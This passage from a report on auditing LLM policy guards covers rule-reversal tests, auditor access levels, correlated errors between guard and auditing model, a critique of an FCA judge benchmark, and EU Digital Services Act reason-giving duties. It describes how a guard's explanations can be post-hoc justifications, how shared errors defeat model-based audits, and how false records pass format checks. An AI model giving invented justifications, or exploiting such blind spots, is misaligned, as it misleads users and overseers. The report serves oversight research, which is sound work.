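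For m = 10 and ρ = 0.3, this comes to 108, and the margin around 75% doubles to about 8 points.

On this evidence, the operator may make three claims about this version of the guard, under this policy and on cases like those in the test:

- It followed a change in the retention limit in about 75% of pairs (71 to 79%).
- Rewording the policy changed about 4 points more verdicts than rerunning it did (0.5 to 7.5 points).
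- It cites the wrong rule in fewer than about 1% of its correct flags.

A log entry does not prove that the guard applied the limit, because the guard failed to follow the change in a quarter of the pairs, however reliably it cited the rule. The tests also do not show that the explanations describe how the guard decided. They did not cover the company's other rules or any records kept for 90 days or less, which the guard should pass under either limit.

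Whether 75% is good enough depends on what happens after the verdict. A company might accept 75% if a person reviews every flagged record, but not if software deletes those records automatically.

### What each level of access permits

How much of this an auditor can do depends on what the operator or provider lets her see and change.

| Access | What she can test | What she cannot test |
|---|---|---|
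| Past log entries | Whether rule, verdict and explanation agree | Whether any verdict depends on the rule |
| Verdicts on her own cases and policies | Rule reversals, rewordings and changed facts | Anything about the explanations |
| Explanations as well | Agreement on new cases, and predictions from explanations | Whether the explanation produced the verdict |
| The model's weights | Effects of altering the rationale or the model's internal activity | No test is closed to her, but results can still be ambiguous |

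An auditor can sometimes reject a log using only the guard's verdicts, but she should be able to supply her own policy. If the operator lets her submit cases but keeps the policy fixed, she can change the record's age but not the 90-day limit. She might then conclude that the guard applies the limit when it is only biased against old records in general.

The auditor should find out whether the guard's explanation is the text it generated before its verdict, a summary of that text, or a justification generated afterwards.

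An auditor who has a guard's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can alter the guard's rationale and let it continue to a verdict. Some hosted services may allow this too, but with the weights she can also keep an exact copy of the guard. She can compute a checksum, a short code that changes if the file changes, and use it later to confirm that the operator is still running the version she tested. An auditor can do all of this with gpt-oss-safeguard because its weights are public.

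### Who should run the audit

The operator knows its rules best but has an interest in a good result. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026), a study of what records of decisions need to contain, describes a survey of 100 practitioners about keeping records for accountability. Some respondents described colleagues who changed the timing or content of records, or falsified them. The study also draws on a result by Zhao and colleagues that a log written only by the organisation under audit cannot show that it is complete.

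An outside auditor can partly make up for this by sending test cases through the live system without telling the operator which ones they are. She then checks that every case appears in the log with the verdict the system gave her. This detects missing or altered entries among her own cases and lets her estimate how common they are, provided the operator can't recognise the tests.

Another language model can audit a guard faster and at lower cost than people can, but if the two models are similar, they may make the same mistakes. If both give the same wrong verdict on the same 10% of cases, the audit will find none of the guard's errors.

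| | Unrelated errors | Mostly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81% | 88% |
| Only the guard wrong | 9% | 2% |
| Only the auditing model wrong | 9% | 2% |
| Both wrong | 1% | 8% |
| Agreement | 82% | 96% |

The auditing model detects a guard's error only when it disagrees with the guard. It detects 90% of the guard's errors in the left column but only 20% in the right. However, the operator would see higher agreement in the right column and might take that as a sign of quality.

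A model from another developer may be a better auditor. In every pair of safety judges that Weng and colleagues compared, both verdicts flipped in fewer than a fifth of the cases where at least one did, so a second model could catch many errors caused by wording. It might still misinterpret a rule in the same way as the guard, since models from different developers learn from much of the same text. People should therefore check a random sample of the cases where the two models agree, as well as those where they differ.

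### An existing test on four measures

*A Four-Axis Trustworthiness Benchmark for LLM-as-Judge in Principle-Based Regulation* (Sarkar, 2026) combines several of these checks in one test. It covers two standards from the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms in the UK. A rule in the COBS rulebook requires advertisements to be "fair, clear and not misleading", and the Consumer Duty requires firms to deliver good outcomes for ordinary customers. Both require judgement, so a program can't check compliance by comparing two numbers.

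The benchmark, released in August 2026, has 168 invented scenarios about cryptoasset promotions: 100 original, 30 paraphrased, 28 with misleading phrases added and 10 borderline. Sarkar scores each judge on accuracy, on how well it maintains that accuracy when scenarios are paraphrased or misleading phrases are added, and on calibration, which is whether its stated confidence matches how often it is right. The main judge is gpt-oss-120b, the general model from which OpenAI made gpt-oss-safeguard. Another judge, Kimi K2.6, comes from a different developer.

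| Result for gpt-oss-120b | COBS | Consumer Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, original scenarios | 96% | 74% |
| Accuracy, misleading phrases added | 92% | 27% |
| Calibration error after adjustment | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Agreement with Kimi, original (κ) | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| Agreement with Kimi, phrases added (κ) | 0.57 | 0.16 |

Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. It was 0.22 to 0.27 before Sarkar adjusted the scores using 20 scenarios set aside for that purpose, so an operator could not have read the judge's unadjusted confidence as a probability.

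Sarkar attributes the most striking result, the fall from 74% to 27%, to "compliance theatre", in which a firm adds the right phrases without changing what it does. But the sample is tiny. The published percentages fit 4 right answers out of 15 for the Consumer Duty and 12 out of 13 for COBS, and with 4 out of 15 the true accuracy could be from about 11% to 52%. The added phrases may also have changed the correct answer in some cases. One phrase, "Client can absorb a total loss", is a claim about the customer. If it is true, it bears on whether the product suits that person, so a judge that takes it into account is not necessarily making a mistake.

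The judges' low agreement on these scenarios shows that they reacted differently, but not which of them was right, and the paper doesn't give Kimi's accuracy. Low agreement therefore doesn't support Sarkar's claim that the fault lies in the model and not in the test. The two judges had already agreed only moderately on the original Consumer Duty scenarios. There was also no independent check on the scenarios' labels, because gpt-oss-120b wrote each scenario to fit a chosen verdict, that verdict was used as the right answer, and no outside expert reviewed the labels.

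The benchmark also omits the most important test of whether a judge follows its rules, which is to reverse a standard and see whether the verdict changes. Sarkar rewords the promotions but not the standards. A judge with a good general sense of honest advertising could do well on all four measures without using the standard in its prompt.

The paper's own scoring method, CECA, compares a promotion with example phrases and calculates exactly how much each example contributed to the score. Its explanations are therefore faithful by construction, but the versions tested were right only 50 to 54% of the time on the original scenarios, about as often as guessing would be, so an auditor has to report accuracy as well as faithfulness.

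### Whether a guard's explanation can meet a legal duty to give reasons

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires hosting services, which store information for their users, to explain decisions to restrict users' content. They might consider using a guard's rationale as the explanation. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, hosting services include cloud and web hosting companies, social networks, app stores and marketplaces. The duty would not normally cover a company that uses a guard to check an agent working in the company's own database, because no hosting service user's content has been restricted.

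Article 17 of the act, in the Council of the EU's text, requires a hosting service to send a user a "clear and specific statement of reasons" when it removes or restricts their content, payments or account because the content is illegal or breaks the service's terms. The duty applies however the service made the decision, but only if it has the user's electronic contact details and the content isn't deceptive commercial material posted in bulk. The table lists what the statement must contain and where a service that uses a guard could get each item.

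| Required content | Possible source |
|---|---|
| The restriction and, where relevant, its duration and territory | The system that carries out the decision |
| The facts and circumstances relied on, including whether someone had reported the content | The guard's explanation, and the record of reports |
| Any use of automated means in detecting the content or deciding | The system's records |
| The law or contract term relied on, and why the content falls under it | The guard's citation and explanation |
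| How the user can challenge the decision | Standard text |

A guard could therefore write the hardest parts of the statement, but not all of it. If a marketplace removes an advertisement for a knife, the guard might cite a rule against blades longer than 15 centimetres and add that the seller describes a 20-centimetre blade. This is more useful to the seller than "your advertisement broke our terms".

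Whether the guard's explanation would satisfy Article 17 depends partly on what it means to "rely on" a fact. On one reading, the marketplace relies on whatever reasons it officially adopts, so an explanation that gives the right rule and facts would be acceptable even if the guard had reacted to the word "tactical". On a stricter reading, the facts relied on are those that led to the decision, and the same explanation would be false. The article does not settle this for decisions made by a language model. To comply under both readings, a service needs evidence that the guard's verdicts depend on the facts it cites.

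Courts face a similar problem when they review public bodies. Brandes describes a rule in American administrative law under which a court judges an agency on the grounds it gave when it acted. The agency may later elaborate on those grounds but may not add new ones. The rule doesn't govern private platforms, and it would be a poor test for guards because a guard can produce a verdict and an invented justification within the same second, without the months of delay that would make an agency's reasons suspicious.

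Article 17 also requires reasons "as precise and specific as reasonably possible", and enough information for the user to challenge the decision effectively. A guard that cites one broken rule and omits another could fail this requirement even if everything it writes is true. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026) points out that no benchmark or official guidance fixes how specific the reasons must be, so in practice the services decide how much detail to give.

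Current practice sets a low standard. Online platforms have to file statements explaining their moderation decisions in a public database, and Ranucci and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 99.8% of these rely on the platform's own terms rather than a law. Brandes examined 25 statements from 25 platforms and found that 18 had no free text explaining why the content fell under the rule. The exact number is uncertain because a language model coded the statements and Brandes checked its work. In a complaint about Instagram, the German civil rights organisation GFF likewise alleges that users often cannot tell why a post broke the rules.

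Rationales from guards would make such statements more specific, but not necessarily more truthful. A seller can tell that a vague reason is missing something, but may waste an appeal on a precise, false one. Outsiders could not easily detect false reasons, because the public database leaves out the content itself. A false record also passes every automatic check of its format. In a test on invented records, Brandes found that a format check accepted a record whose rule and claim were empty.

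Two other duties in the act are more relevant to an audit. Under Article 15, services above a certain size must publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. They could include figures from an audit, although the article does not require them to report whether verdicts depend on the rules. Under Article 20, online platforms other than the smallest must let users complain, and qualified staff must supervise the decisions on those complaints, so a guard cannot decide them alone.

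Complaints can also supply cases for the next audit. According to the European Commission, platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed through internal complaint systems. This figure doesn't measure the overall error rate of guards, because users are more likely to appeal decisions they think are wrong, and people made some of the original decisions. But if a platform reverses a decision without having changed the rule, the guard may have misjudged the case, and the auditor can compare the reason the user first got with the reason for the reversal.
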